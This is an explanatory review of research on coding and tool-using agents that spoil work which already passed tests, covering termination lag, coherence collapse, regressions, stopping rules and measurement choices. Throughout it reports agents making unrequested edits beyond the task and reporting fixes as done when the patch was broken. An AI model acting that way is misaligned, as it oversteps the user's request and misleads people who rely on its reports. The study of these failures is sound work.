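# How coding and tool-using agents break work that already succeeded

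## What does it mean to break work that already succeeded?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project in a loop. It issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, until it judges the task finished. Other agents work the same way with different tools to book flights, send emails or issue refunds. Agents often keep working after the task is done. The extra steps are usually harmless, but sometimes the agent rewrites a fix that was already right, breaks a feature that used to work, edits code it wasn't asked to change, or charges a customer a second time.

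### The loop and the harness

A language model on its own only produces text. The program that turns this text into action is called the harness, or scaffold in some papers. Anthropic describes the harness as the system that processes inputs, coordinates tool calls and returns results. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains how this works in the company's own coding agent. The harness puts the user's request into the model's instructions. The model then either requests a tool call, such as opening a file or running the tests, or writes a message to the user. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to what the model reads, and queries the model again. Each pass through this loop is a step, and a complete attempt at a task, from first step to submission, is a run.

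The agent's loop ends when the model sends a message to the user, such as OpenAI's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for". At that point the work is complete "from the agent's perspective", but nobody else has confirmed it. The model decides when to stop based on what the harness has shown it. If it is still uncertain, it can always take another step, and that step may be an edit.

### How a benchmark grades a patch

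A patch is the full set of changes a run has made to the code so far, stored as a list of lines to add and lines to remove. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of grading patches that much of the later research uses. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 popular open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a human developer has already resolved with a change that also modified the project's tests.

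The researchers used that history to work out which tests a correct fix should pass. They ran the relevant test files with and without the developer's fix and sorted the tests by result. A fail-to-pass test fails before the fix and passes after it, so it shows whether the bug is gone. A pass-to-pass test passes both times, so it shows whether something that used to work still does. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. All of them come from test files that the developer changed, so they check the code around the fix, not the whole project.

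The agent receives the issue and the code but never sees these tests. When it submits, the grading program restores the original project, adds the developer's tests, applies the agent's patch and runs both groups of tests. The patch resolves the task only if every test passes, so a patch that passes 51 tests out of 52 scores the same as no patch. OpenAI had professional developers screen the tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents the 500 tasks they kept. Many studies of what agents do to finished work use that subset.

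By convention, a patch is correct if it passes the hidden tests, but these tests can reject correct patches and accept incorrect ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not reliably solve. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the 500 tasks in the set. The most common flaw was a test that accepts only one of several working implementations. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* puts the share of broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, at about 30%, and some of those have tests so limited that an incomplete fix passes. If a test is too strict, an agent that replaces one working implementation with another can appear to have broken its own fix.

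### Three senses of "already succeeded"

Work can succeed by passing the hidden tests or by passing the agent's self-tests, which are the tests the agent runs itself, whether it wrote them or found them in the project. Or the user may accept the work by merging it, saying so, or moving on to the next request.

Work often succeeds in one of these senses but not another. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, cite a review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which maintainers of three Python projects read 296 patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests and would have rejected roughly half. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 consecutive requests on the same code. They found that the agents submitted their work once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed an error.

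An agent can observe its self-tests and, if the user tells it, the user's acceptance. It cannot observe the hidden tests, which run after it has stopped. Outside a benchmark there are usually no hidden tests, only users who will run into the defect later. So an agent with a correct patch at step 10 cannot be sure the patch is correct, and it would be unfair to count every later step as waste. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) measured in *Termination Lag* how long agents keep working after their first correct patch, and they accept that some checking is necessary for this reason. A careful human developer with a new fix and one test would also run the neighbouring tests and read the code that calls the function. Neither activity changes the patch, but a check that leads to an edit can break it.

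A user's acceptance is better evidence that work succeeded than a test the agent just wrote for itself, so an agent has less excuse for reopening accepted work. Acceptance is still not proof, because users sometimes accept work they haven't read. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the next request arrives in a new conversation whether or not the hidden tests passed, so the agent has no record of whether the existing code works.

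### A fix found and lost

In an invented case, a calendar library's function for reading dates crashes on any timestamp ending in "Z", the standard mark for Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). At step 10 the agent adds a few lines that recognise the "Z" and set the time zone to UTC. The patch passes the one fail-to-pass test, which checks that the result is in UTC, and all 51 pass-to-pass tests. The agent doesn't see these results. It writes its own test, which checks only that the function no longer crashes, and that test passes. From step 11 to step 24 it reads the surrounding code and reruns the project's tests, which all pass.

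At step 25 the agent finds its new lines clumsy and simplifies them, so that the function just cuts off a trailing letter before it reads the rest. The function still does not crash, but it now returns a time with no time zone. The agent's own test still passes because it never checked the time zone, and the older tests pass because none of them used a "Z". At step 30 the agent submits and reports that the issue is fixed. The fail-to-pass test fails, so the grading program records the task as unresolved.

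An agent that never found the right file would get the same score as one that wrote a correct fix and then broke it. Telling them apart requires saving the patch after every step and testing each version, as Cim and colleagues do. Pass-to-pass tests don't reveal the difference either, because they compare the final code with the original project, which did not contain the fix. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes real cases of this, in which a model reviewed existing patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks without running any tests. In two tasks the paper singles out, the reviewed patch failed the fail-to-pass test while all the pass-to-pass tests, 40 in one task and 25 in the other, still passed.

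Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, found real runs that closely resemble the invented one. In one task, a text field in Django, a Python framework for building websites, added a length check even when nobody had set a maximum length. The developers fixed this with a single condition. An agent running the model Qwen3-32B wrote exactly that fix at turn 34, and Kim and colleagues confirmed that this version passes the full set of tests. Fourteen steps later, the agent made the same fix again, but this time it replaced a larger block of text and deleted a neighbouring line that the field needed to start up. Its final patch contained only a leftover script for reproducing the bug.

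### Four forms of the problem

In the date example, an agent rewrites its own correct patch and breaks it. The breakage is visible only in a record of the intermediate versions.

An agent can also break tests that passed before it started work. If the agent in the example had changed how the function reads two-digit years while adding support for "Z", a pass-to-pass test might have failed. This is the ordinary meaning of regression, a test or behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. An agent can cause a regression without first producing a correct patch, because even its first edit can break something that earlier authors got working.

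Unrequested edits are harder to identify, because they may break nothing. An agent might fix a bug but also rename three variables, reformat the file and add a page of documentation, all of which someone has to read. Tests are a poor way to measure such edits, and some edits aren't graded at all. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) points out that SWE-bench's grading resets the test files, so an agent's changes to them cannot affect the result. The study instead divides each patch into units and counts the unnecessary ones. A unit is a continuous block of changed lines in one file. Blocks with at most one unchanged line between them count as one unit, and so does a new or deleted file.

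In the remaining form, the work that already succeeded is an action an agent took through a tool. Anthropic distinguishes what an agent reports from the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Suppose the airline's system records the booking, but the confirmation fails to arrive. The agent tries again, gets a confirmation, and reports success, but the database now holds two reservations. This is a duplicate effect, a write (a call that changes something outside the agent) that takes effect more often than the task requires. It has consequences before anyone reviews it, unlike a bad edit in a draft.

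One edit can take several of these forms at once. An unrequested clean-up that breaks an old test is both over-editing and a regression, and two studies may label it differently.

### What researchers count

Studies that define a regression the same way can still report very different rates because they divide by different totals. Alonso and colleagues ran a small open model on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks and obtained 86 patches. Those patches failed 562 of 9,245 pass-to-pass tests, or 6.08%. But 26 of the 86 patches, or 30.2%, broke at least one test.

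Breakage rates commonly use one of four units. The rate per test is the share of pass-to-pass tests that failed, out of all those that ran. The rate per patch is the share of patches that broke at least one test. The rate per run uses all attempts as the denominator, including those in which the agent submitted nothing. The rate per chain applies when an agent handles a series of requests on the same code, and is the share of chains in which something broke at any point.

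An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Ten chains of ten requests each make 100 runs. The agent submits a patch in 80 of them, and 50 pass-to-pass tests run on each patch, which gives 4,000 test results. Eight patches, spread across six chains, break five tests each.

| Unit | Broken | Out of | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 40 | 4,000 | 1% |
| Run | 8 | 100 | 8% |
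| Patch | 8 | 80 | 10% |
| Chain | 6 | 10 | 60% |

An agent that breaks 1% of tests sounds safe and one that damages 60% of projects sounds unusable, and they are the same agent.

The rate per test also depends heavily on the few patches that break the most tests. If one of the eight patches had broken all 50 of its tests, the rate per test would have more than doubled, to 2.1%, and the other three rates would not have changed. In Alonso and colleagues' data, two patches account for 402 of the 562 failures, one failing all 322 of its tests and the other all 80. Alonso and colleagues prefer the rate per test because it reflects how severe the breakage is. The rate per patch is more useful to a developer who wants to know how often a patch will break something.

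The chance that a chain contains at least one break grows with its length. If each request has an independent chance *p* of breaking something, the chance of at least one break in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 8%, that is 57% for ten requests and 81% for twenty. A high rate per chain can therefore correspond to a low rate per request. The ten models that Cuadron and Gupta tested broke a passing test somewhere in 23% to 43% of their 20-request chains, which by this formula corresponds to only about 1.3% to 2.8% per request. Independence is a rough assumption, since the same agents failed a request about twice as often when the code it built on was already broken.

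Studies also differ in which cases they include. Cim and colleagues count runs, but only those that held a correct patch at some step; 1% to 8% of these ended with an incorrect patch. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) counts individual user requirements. Of the requirements that had worked and were checked again, 11.4% failed a later check.

Measures of breakage also differ in whether they count damage that the agent later repairs. Cuadron and Gupta compare the code after each request with the code just before it, so a chain counts as damaged even if the agent fixes the broken test three requests later. Losing a fix from an earlier request also counts. SWE-bench checks the code only once, at the end, so it doesn't count ten tests that an agent breaks at step 12 and repairs at step 20.

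## How often do agents spoil a correct patch before submitting it?

When Cim and colleagues tested every version of each agent's patch, between 1% and 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch ended with an incorrect one. Kim and colleagues started from failed runs and classified 39.7% of the failures they sorted as "coherence collapse". The percentages differ so much mainly because they measure different things.

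### Saving and grading every version

Cim and colleagues put a logging proxy between the harness and the model. Before forwarding each request to the model, the proxy saved the current patch while the agent was idle. It built the patch in a temporary Git index, so the agent's working files stayed as they were. The researchers graded each distinct patch once with the benchmark's official procedure after the run had ended, so the results could not influence the agent.

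Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, used a similar technique to study when a harness should restart a struggling agent. They ran the official grader after every action in 194 runs. Those runs covered only 19 tasks from the mathematics library SymPy, whereas Cim and colleagues covered whole benchmarks.

The time to first correct patch, *F*, is the step at which the patch first passes the hidden tests. If the run ends at step *S*, the termination lag is *S* − *F*, and dividing the lag by *S* gives the share of the run that came after the fix. An agent that writes a correct fix at step 10 and submits at step 30 has a lag of 20 steps, or 67% of the run.

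Most of the data come from two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Laguna-XS.2. Each attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and all 300 of SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. Another open model, Seed-OSS-36B, worked on SWE-bench Pro, and the commercial models Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna worked on Verified. All five ran in OpenHands, an open-source harness. Qwen3-Coder also repeated Verified in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. Laguna-XS.2 could take up to 250 steps per task, Seed-OSS up to 150, and the other models up to 100.

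### Early fixes and long endings

When these agents reached a correct patch, their first change to the source code often already passed the hidden tests. This happened in 82% of such runs for Qwen3-Coder on Verified, 80% for GPT-6 Luna, 48% for Laguna-XS.2 on Multilingual, and 38% for Seed-OSS on Pro, the lowest of the six settings. Agents needed between 1.3 and 3.6 distinct patches on average, including the correct one.

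Across the two models and two benchmarks at the core of the study, a median of 35% to 60% of a solved run's steps came after the first correct patch. In its solved runs on Verified, Qwen3-Coder typically reached the correct patch at step 30 and took 16 more steps, while Laguna-XS.2 reached it at step 38 and took 57 more. The commercial models worked faster but spent a similar share of their runs on steps after the fix. Haiku 5.5 had a correct patch by step 9 and then took 10 more steps (54% of its run), and GPT-6 Luna took 6 more (36%). Changing the harness made little difference to this share. For Qwen3-Coder it was 37% in mini-SWE-agent and 35% in OpenHands, although the model solved fewer tasks in mini-SWE-agent (32.4% against 43.8%).

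Most of this extra work was checking. Agents spent 48% to 63% of the steps after the fix running tests, writing new checks and building the project, and another 15% to 29% reading or searching the code. Further source edits took only 2% to 6% of the steps, except for Seed-OSS on Pro, where they took 19%.

Reading a file cannot break a patch, so the number of later edits ought to matter more than the length of the lag. Multiplying the median lag by the share of edits gives a rough estimate of that number. By this estimate, on Verified, Laguna-XS.2 made about two more source edits per run after it had a correct patch, and Qwen3-Coder made about one in every three runs. Laguna-XS.2's correct patch broke at some point in 16% of runs, and Qwen3-Coder's in 4%. GPT-6 Luna fits this pattern less well, because it edited about as rarely as Qwen3-Coder by the same estimate, yet its correct patch broke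 in 12% of runs.

### From lost patches to benchmark points

Between 61% and 96% of the runs that reached a correct patch kept it correct to the end. The rest broke it, but most of those runs restored it before submitting. The first three columns below are from Cim and colleagues and show shares of the runs that reached a correct patch. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model and benchmark | Stayed correct | Broke, then correct again | Ended broken | Tasks solved | Points lost |
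|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Verified | 96% | 3% | 1% | 43.8% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Multilingual | 82% | 10% | 8% | 22.3% | 1.9 |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 84% | 11% | 5% | 56.0% | 2.9 |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 61% | 31% | 8% | 48.0% | 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 88% | 8% | 4% | – | – |
| Seed-OSS-36B, Pro | 79% | 17% | 4% | – | – |

Laguna-XS.2 on Multilingual shows how the last column works. The agent solved 48.0% of 300 tasks, or 144. These runs either kept a correct patch or broke one and recovered it, and they make up 92% of the runs that ever held one. So about 157 runs held a correct patch, and about 13 of them broke it and did not recover it. If the agent had stopped whenever it reached a correct patch, it would have scored about 52%, a little over 4 points higher. Qwen3-Coder also lost 8% of its correct patches on Multilingual, but this lowered its score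 by only about 2 points because it reached a correct patch much less often.

These counts are small, and Cim and colleagues ran each task only once, so a second run would probably change them. Seed-OSS's row is the least reliable because it solved few tasks. Overly strict hidden tests may account for some of the losses.

An agent also can't always stop at the right point, because it has only its own tests to go by. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) found in *Done, But Still Working* that edits made after those tests pass can help or harm on balance, depending on the model and the harness.

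Agents had no way of knowing that a patch had broken, so the repairs in the second column probably come partly from the proxy saving half-finished work. If an agent renames a function in one step and updates the code that calls it in the next, the version in between fails even though the agent made no mistake.

Some agents also undo a fix on purpose. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) traces a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The agent's first edit reproduced the reference patch, the fix written by the project's developers. The agent then restored the original file to see how the unfixed code behaved, and in doing so found a second, unrelated bug. It fixed that bug, restored its first fix and passed. Grading every version would count this run as one that broke a correct patch and recovered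 it, although the agent removed the patch deliberately.

### Failures in the right place

Kim and colleagues had 16,758 finished runs to work with, from GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and five Qwen3 models of 8 to 480 billion parameters. The runs came from three harnesses and two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and PolyBench Verified, which has 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. Kim and colleagues compared each run with the reference patch in three stages:

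- Search is the share of the files changed in the reference patch that the agent opened.
- Read is the share of the changed functions that appeared in what the agent looked at.
- Edit is the share of the changed functions that the agent modified.

They assigned each failed run to the first stage at which its share fell below half. Suppose the reference patch changes two functions in one file. An agent that never opens the file fails at search. An agent that reads both functions but modifies only a third fails at edit. They put runs that clear all three stages but still fail the hidden tests in a separate group, for agents that changed the right functions in the wrong way.

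This last group is the largest for the stronger models. It accounts for 68.1% of GPT-5's failures on SWE-bench Verified with the SWE-Agent harness. In 41.1% of its failures, the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, never opened enough of the right files. This problem is more basic than poor editing, and it was the model's most common or close to it.

An agent can edit the right function and still get the fix wrong, so Kim and colleagues further divided the 914 failed SWE-Agent runs on SWE-bench Verified that had reached the right function. They used a fixed rule based on how many of the reference patch's deleted lines appeared in the agent's edits, how much of its added text did, and how many times the agent edited the file. The largest theme was coherence collapse, with 363 of the 914 runs. They named its two sub-types confused thrashing and near-correct corrupted.

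Thrashing accounts for 266 of the 914 runs (29.1%). In these runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits survived into the final patch. The rule applies this label only after setting aside runs whose edits came close to the reference patch, so most thrashing runs probably never contained a correct fix. In one run that never had a correct fix to spoil, GPT-5 was supposed to correct how Django reads two-digit years in dates. It replaced the year logic with code for extracting months and days, which was the wrong approach, and then rewrote it. Two more edits failed because the text they were meant to replace was no longer there, and the final patch changed an unrelated file.

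The near-correct corrupted sub-type covers 97 runs (10.6%). In these runs, the agent at some point wrote more than half of the reference patch's changes, by both measures of overlap, but a later edit overwrote or spoiled them. The damaging edit typically came six steps later.

Thrashing accounts for 10.5% of these failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 52.9% in the longest. Kim and colleagues warn that thrashing may itself make runs longer, since it adds steps. Near-correct corruption stays at about 10% to 11% regardless of run length, so it is hard to blame on a model losing track of a long conversation.

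A second member of the team labelled 100 of the failures by hand without seeing the rule's answers. With the failures grouped into three broad categories, the person and the rule agreed on 90. In the other 10, the person saw coherence collapse and the rule did not, so the rule may undercount it. Kim and colleagues sorted only SWE-Agent runs this way. On PolyBench, coherence collapse made up a smaller share of failures, 32.3% of 455, just behind the 33.9% in which the agent edited the right place with the wrong logic.

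### Five lost fixes, restored

The label "near-correct" seems generous for one of the runs that Kim and colleagues present as an example, in which GPT-5 worked on the plotting library matplotlib. The reference patch imports a different class and uses that class in a type check. GPT-5 changed the import at turn 48. At turn 70 it also changed the check, but added an extra lookup that made the tests fail. Kim and colleagues write that the import change alone would have been enough. That looks doubtful, because the unchanged check would still have referred to a class that the file no longer imported. If so, GPT-5 had only half of the fix at turn 48 and then got the other half wrong.

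They did compare the mid-run edits in the 97 runs with the reference patch more closely, one block of changed lines at a time. Apart from whitespace, the edit was identical to the reference in 5 runs and nearly identical in 25. It matched only in part in 66 runs and did not match in 1.

For each of the 5 identical cases, Kim and colleagues rebuilt the patch as it stood at that point and submitted it to the official SWE-bench grading. All 5 passed every test, so in these runs the agent had solved the task and then broken its own solution. One of them is the Django length check that Qwen3-32B fixed and then broke.

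Kim and colleagues take the result as support for a checkpoint, a mechanism in the harness that freezes an edit once it passes the tests. The result shows that the frozen version would have been worth submitting. It is weaker evidence that a harness could have identified that version, because they found the 5 versions by comparing them with the reference patch and didn't rerun any agent with a checkpoint. The simplest design they describe runs the fail-to-pass tests after every edit to the relevant code, which would multiply the number of test runs by 10 to 40. Outside a benchmark, those tests usually don't exist yet, so a checkpoint would have to rely on the agent's self-tests.

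They also tried to test the 25 nearly identical edits, but the rebuilt patches lacked line numbers and did not apply reliably. A checkpoint could therefore have saved between 5 and 30 near-correct runs.

### Why one study finds 8% and the other 39.7%

The 39.7% is a share of the failed runs in which the agent had edited the right functions. Kim and colleagues also report the same runs as 22.6% of all 1,607 SWE-Agent failures they could analyse on SWE-bench Verified. Nearly three quarters of those runs are thrashing. Excluding them leaves 97 runs, or 6.0% of the 1,607 failures. The 30 runs with an identical or nearly identical edit make up 1.9%, and the 5 proven cases make up 0.3%.

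Cim and colleagues report lost patches as a share of runs that reached a correct patch, most of which succeeded. If their figures are converted to shares of failed runs, lost patches account for about 0.8% of failures for Qwen3-Coder on Verified and about 8% for Laguna-XS.2 on Multilingual. Measured this way, the two studies' results are in the same range.

To judge whether a patch was correct, Cim and colleagues ran the hidden tests on each version, while Kim and colleagues measured how similar its text was to the reference patch. Text similarity can mislead in either direction. A patch with one condition reversed fails despite sharing almost all its text with the reference, and a correct fix written differently may share very little. The second problem is common because agents rarely write a fix in the same words. Gupta and colleagues gathered about 82 successful runs for each SWE-bench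 Verified task that any of their models solved, and most of the patches remained distinct after they merged the near-identical ones.

Of 350 tasks that at least two models solved in Kim and colleagues' data, the successful models changed exactly the same functions in 93.7%. The reference patch is therefore a good guide to where a fix belongs, but it can't reliably show whether a given fix works. For this reason, the 5 proven cases are a minimum, and the 97 is a rough estimate that could be too high or too low. The 1% to 8% from Cim and colleagues is a better estimate of how often agents spoil a correct patch.

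### What is known about stronger models

GPT-5, from 2025, is the strongest model in Kim and colleagues' data. Coherence collapse, including thrashing, made up 33.3% of its failures in the right functions, or about 37 of its 500 tasks, compared with 48.5% for Qwen3-32B. Cim and colleagues used newer models, Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, but neither is its maker's most capable, and they report what happened to correct patches only for GPT-6 Luna. Its 4% is the only measured rate for a recent commercial model.

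Gupta and colleagues studied stronger models, again by comparing the text of the code. For each task, they collected the patches that had passed in any of 105 attempts. After every edit in a run, they measured how much of the closest passing patch was still missing from the code, and they counted an edit as a step backwards if it increased the missing part. In solved runs on SWE-bench Verified, steps backwards made up 9.0% of the edits that moved Claude Opus 5.0 either towards or away from a solution. The share was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 16.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. This share had little to do with how many tasks a model solved. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 80.8% of the tasks, but their shares were 9.4% and 14.2%. On SWE-bench Pro, every model's share was below 6%.

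All of these runs ended in success, so the percentages describe detours from which the agents recovered. Gupta and colleagues also show one detour that ended in failure, by Gemini 3 Flash on a Django task. Its first edit made the same short rewrite that appears in 22 successful runs. Its next edit replaced the rewrite with a longer guard that had several conditions. The agent trimmed the guard three times but never went back to the rewrite, and it failed the task.

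High scores also limit how many correct patches an agent can have spoiled. Opus 5.0 solved 96.6% of SWE-bench Verified in Gupta and colleagues' harness, so it can have spoiled correct patches on at most the 3.4% of tasks it failed. Harder tasks leave more room for such losses, and both open models in Cim and colleagues' study lost a larger share of their correct patches on Multilingual, where they solved less, than on Verified. The closest evidence for strong models on harder work comes from Deep-SWE, a benchmark whose tasks need much larger changes. Gupta and colleagues found almost no backward movement by GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.7 on it. But they ran the hidden tests only on the final patches, so they would have missed a small edit that broke a correct solution without removing any of its lines.

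## Do edits made after the tests pass help or harm?

Cim and colleagues' figure of 1% to 8% has no matching figure for improvements, because an edit to a patch that already passes the hidden tests can only keep that result or spoil it. When a patch has passed only the agent's self-tests, it may still be wrong, so another edit might fix it.

Yang and colleagues counted both outcomes in about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified. They ran their main model, Qwen3.6-27B, in mini-SWE-agent and in SWE-Agent, a harness with its own file viewer and editor and a review step before submission. They ran the other seven models only in mini-SWE-agent. The runs covered the 371 tasks on which the developers' fix passed the hidden tests in the researchers' setup.

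A command counted as a self-test if it ran the project's test tools after the agent had changed the code. It passed if the output reported passing tests and no failures. After its first passing self-test in mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands, mostly further tests, new test scripts and cleanup. In 80% to 87% of these runs, it then submitted the patch it already had. In SWE-Agent, it ran about 50 more commands after its first passing self-test and submitted that patch unchanged in only 55% to 58% of runs.

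### Testing a stopping rule on finished runs

To evaluate the later edits, the researchers asked what would have happened if each run had ended sooner. The first-pass rule submits the patch at the first passing self-test. The twice-passed rule waits until the tests pass a second time with no edit in between. Neither rule uses the hidden tests.

Yang and colleagues applied the rules to finished runs. A rule that only ends a run cannot affect anything that happens before it acts, so the patch the agent holds at that point is the one it would have submitted under the rule. Grading both that patch and the final one compares the two outcomes within a single run. Comparing scores from separate runs with and without the rule is less reliable, because an agent often gets different results on the same task, and this noise can hide a small effect. Testing a new prompt or a retrained model does take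 new runs, because either one changes the agent's behaviour from the first step.

Comparing a run with itself also removes most of the noise. The researchers calculate that detecting a two-point change in the share of tasks solved takes 56 tasks this way, compared with 1,184 using separate runs, which is more than SWE-bench Verified contains.

The method requires knowing the patch at each step. For older runs, Yang and colleagues rebuilt it by rerunning the recorded commands. The final patch matched the original in 4,009 of 4,012 runs, but this doesn't confirm the patches at earlier steps. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used the same model with mini-SWE-agent and compared the output and the changed files after every command. Only 70 of 94 runs (74%) passed this stricter check, because some commands print values that differ each time.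 The failures probably matter less for a stopping rule, which needs the right patch but not identical output.

### How much stopping costs

Stopping a run early changes its result only if the rule acts, the agent would have gone on to change its patch, and the change would have made a difference to the hidden tests. Yang and colleagues turn this into a formula for the change in the share of tasks solved, Δ*Q*:

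Δ*Q* = −*r* × *u* × *δ*

Here *r* is the share of runs that the rule stops, and *u* is the share of those runs in which the agent went on to submit a different patch. The net repair per change, *δ*, is the share of those runs with a different patch that went from incorrect to correct, minus the share that went from correct to incorrect. The minus sign is there because stopping prevents the repairs as well as the damage.

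To derive the formula, we score each patch 1 if it passes the hidden tests and 0 if it fails, then subtract the final patch's score from the score of the patch at the stopping point. The difference is zero in runs that the rule doesn't stop and in runs whose patch doesn't change after the stopping point. The remaining runs are a share *r* × *u* of the total, and their average difference is −*δ*.

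In SWE-Agent, the twice-passed rule stopped 88 of every 100 runs. In about 35 of those 88 (*u* = 40%), the agent changed its patch after the stopping point. Those 35 runs contained about three more repairs than breakages (*δ* = 0.08), so stopping lost 2.8 points. In mini-SWE-agent, the agent changed its patch after the stopping point in 10% of stopped runs, *δ* was 0.07, and stopping lost 0.3 points. These figures imply that the rule stopped roughly 40 of every 100 mini-SWE-agent runs, about four of which had a later change.

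A late change was therefore worth about the same in both harnesses, but SWE-Agent made many more. Yang and colleagues attribute the larger loss to *u*, although the rule also acted about twice as often in SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent took more steps per run, 93 against 51 on one set of tasks, and ran the project's tests 12 to 16 times instead of 4 to 9. The extra work produced some correct patches: on that set, SWE-Agent solved 80.9% of the tasks and mini-SWE-agent 75.2%, at 2.6 times the cost.

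Most edits made after the first passing self-test did not change whether the patch passed the hidden tests. The agent made such edits in roughly 150 of the 386 SWE-Agent runs. They turned 24 failing patches into passing ones and 3 passing patches into failing ones, so the result stayed the same in more than four out of five of those runs. The net gain of 21 runs is the 5.4 points that the first-pass rule lost.

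The useful edits also came early. In SWE-Agent, *δ* was 0.14 after the first pass and 0.08 after the second. A rule that waited for four passes on the same patch lost nothing on one set of tasks and 0.6 points on another.

The net figure doesn't show all the harm. Yang and colleagues also calculated the best possible score from using the hidden tests to choose between the final patch and the patches that had passed a self-test. For SWE-Agent, this score was 4.4 points above the twice-passed rule, and so about 1.6 points above the finished runs. Those 1.6 points are tasks for which the agent had a correct patch when a self-test passed, but ended with an incorrect one.

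### A model whose later edits did harm

Qwen3.8-27B gained even more from its late edits than Qwen3.6-27B, with a *δ* of 0.24 after the first pass. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's late edits, by contrast, broke more patches than they repaired, with a *δ* of −0.20 after the first pass and −0.18 after the second. Stopping it at the first pass raised the share of tasks it solved by 1.7 points, and stopping it at the second raised that share by 0.9 points.

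The evidence for harm is much weaker than the evidence for help. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 229 runs, so 1.7 points is about four runs. By the formula, the model changed its patch after the first pass in only about 20 runs. Different results in a few of these would have reversed the sign of *δ*. Yang and colleagues do not treat the gain as established.

Four of the other models provide almost no evidence. The project's tests passed during at most 6% of the runs by Qwen3-Coder-30B, two Gemma-4 models and GLM-4.7-Flash, so the rules rarely applied. Qwen3-Coder-30B ran only 34 recognisable test commands in 230 runs and checked its fixes with its own scripts. The researchers also tried counting a script that finished without an error as a pass. Stopping at the first such pass lost 8.7 points for Qwen3.6-27B, so a clean script run is a much weaker sign of success than passing the project's tests.

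You can measure *r* and *u* by watching an agent work, but measuring *δ* requires hidden tests. Yang and colleagues tried to predict each model's loss from its own *r* and *u* and the other models' average *δ*. The predictions were slightly better than those of simpler methods, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the approach failed for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. How often an agent revises its finished work does not show whether the revisions are good.

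### The scoring error

The first analysis by Yang and colleagues made later edits look more harmful than they were. It recorded patches with plain `git diff`, which leaves out staged changes (those marked for inclusion in the next commit). If an agent staged a correct fix before submitting, its final patch appeared empty and failed the hidden tests, although the same fix passed when recorded a few steps earlier. The agent therefore seemed to have destroyed its own work, and a rule that stopped it earlier seemed to have saved the task.

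The researchers corrected the runs in which staging had made the whole patch look empty. The table shows how three rules changed the solved share, in percentage points, compared with letting the runs finish. The last-pass rule lets a run finish, then restores the last patch that passed a self-test if the agent edited it afterwards without seeing the tests pass again.

| Model and runs | Rule | Original scoring | Corrected scoring |
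|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, 115 new tasks | First pass | −3.0 | −3.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 386 new runs | Twice passed | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 386 new runs | Last pass | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 78 tasks from seven new projects | Last pass | +3.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 115 tasks | First pass | +3.0 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 115 tasks | Twice passed | +1.7 | +0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 115 tasks | Last pass | +3.9 | +2.6 |

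Every figure became more favourable to the later edits. The researchers withdrew their earlier claim that reverting to the last passing patch helps Qwen3.6-27B. The later edits still look harmful for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but less so than before.

The correction also overturned the result of a preregistered test. Before the runs, the researchers had specified that the twice-passed rule would count as preserving quality if the 95% confidence interval for the change in solved tasks stayed above −2 points. The 386 new runs met this standard under the original scoring. Under the corrected scoring, the estimated loss is 1 point, but the interval extends below −2. The test therefore showed neither that the rule preserves quality nor that it causes a loss of more than 2 points.

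An outside check did not reveal the error because the researchers had sent the same faulty patches to the official SWE-bench grader, and its verdicts matched theirs. The corrected scoring still leaves out new files and patches that are only partly staged. Cim and colleagues compared each version with the original project, so they could see a fix even if it had been staged.

### The case for continuing

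In about 30% of the runs in which a self-test passed, the patch at that point failed the hidden tests. The choice of test explains part of this. Qwen3.6-27B's patch was correct 60% of the time when the model ran other tests from the project, and 72% of the time when it ran the test file in which the developers later placed the hidden tests. Even that file was an incomplete check because it did not yet contain the hidden tests.

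Agents that keep working after their own tests pass sometimes still have an incorrect patch, but they seldom fix it. In mini-SWE-agent, 25% to 34% of the runs with a passing self-test had an incorrect patch at that point, yet only 2% to 6% went on to reach a correct one. In SWE-Agent, 7% to 9% did.

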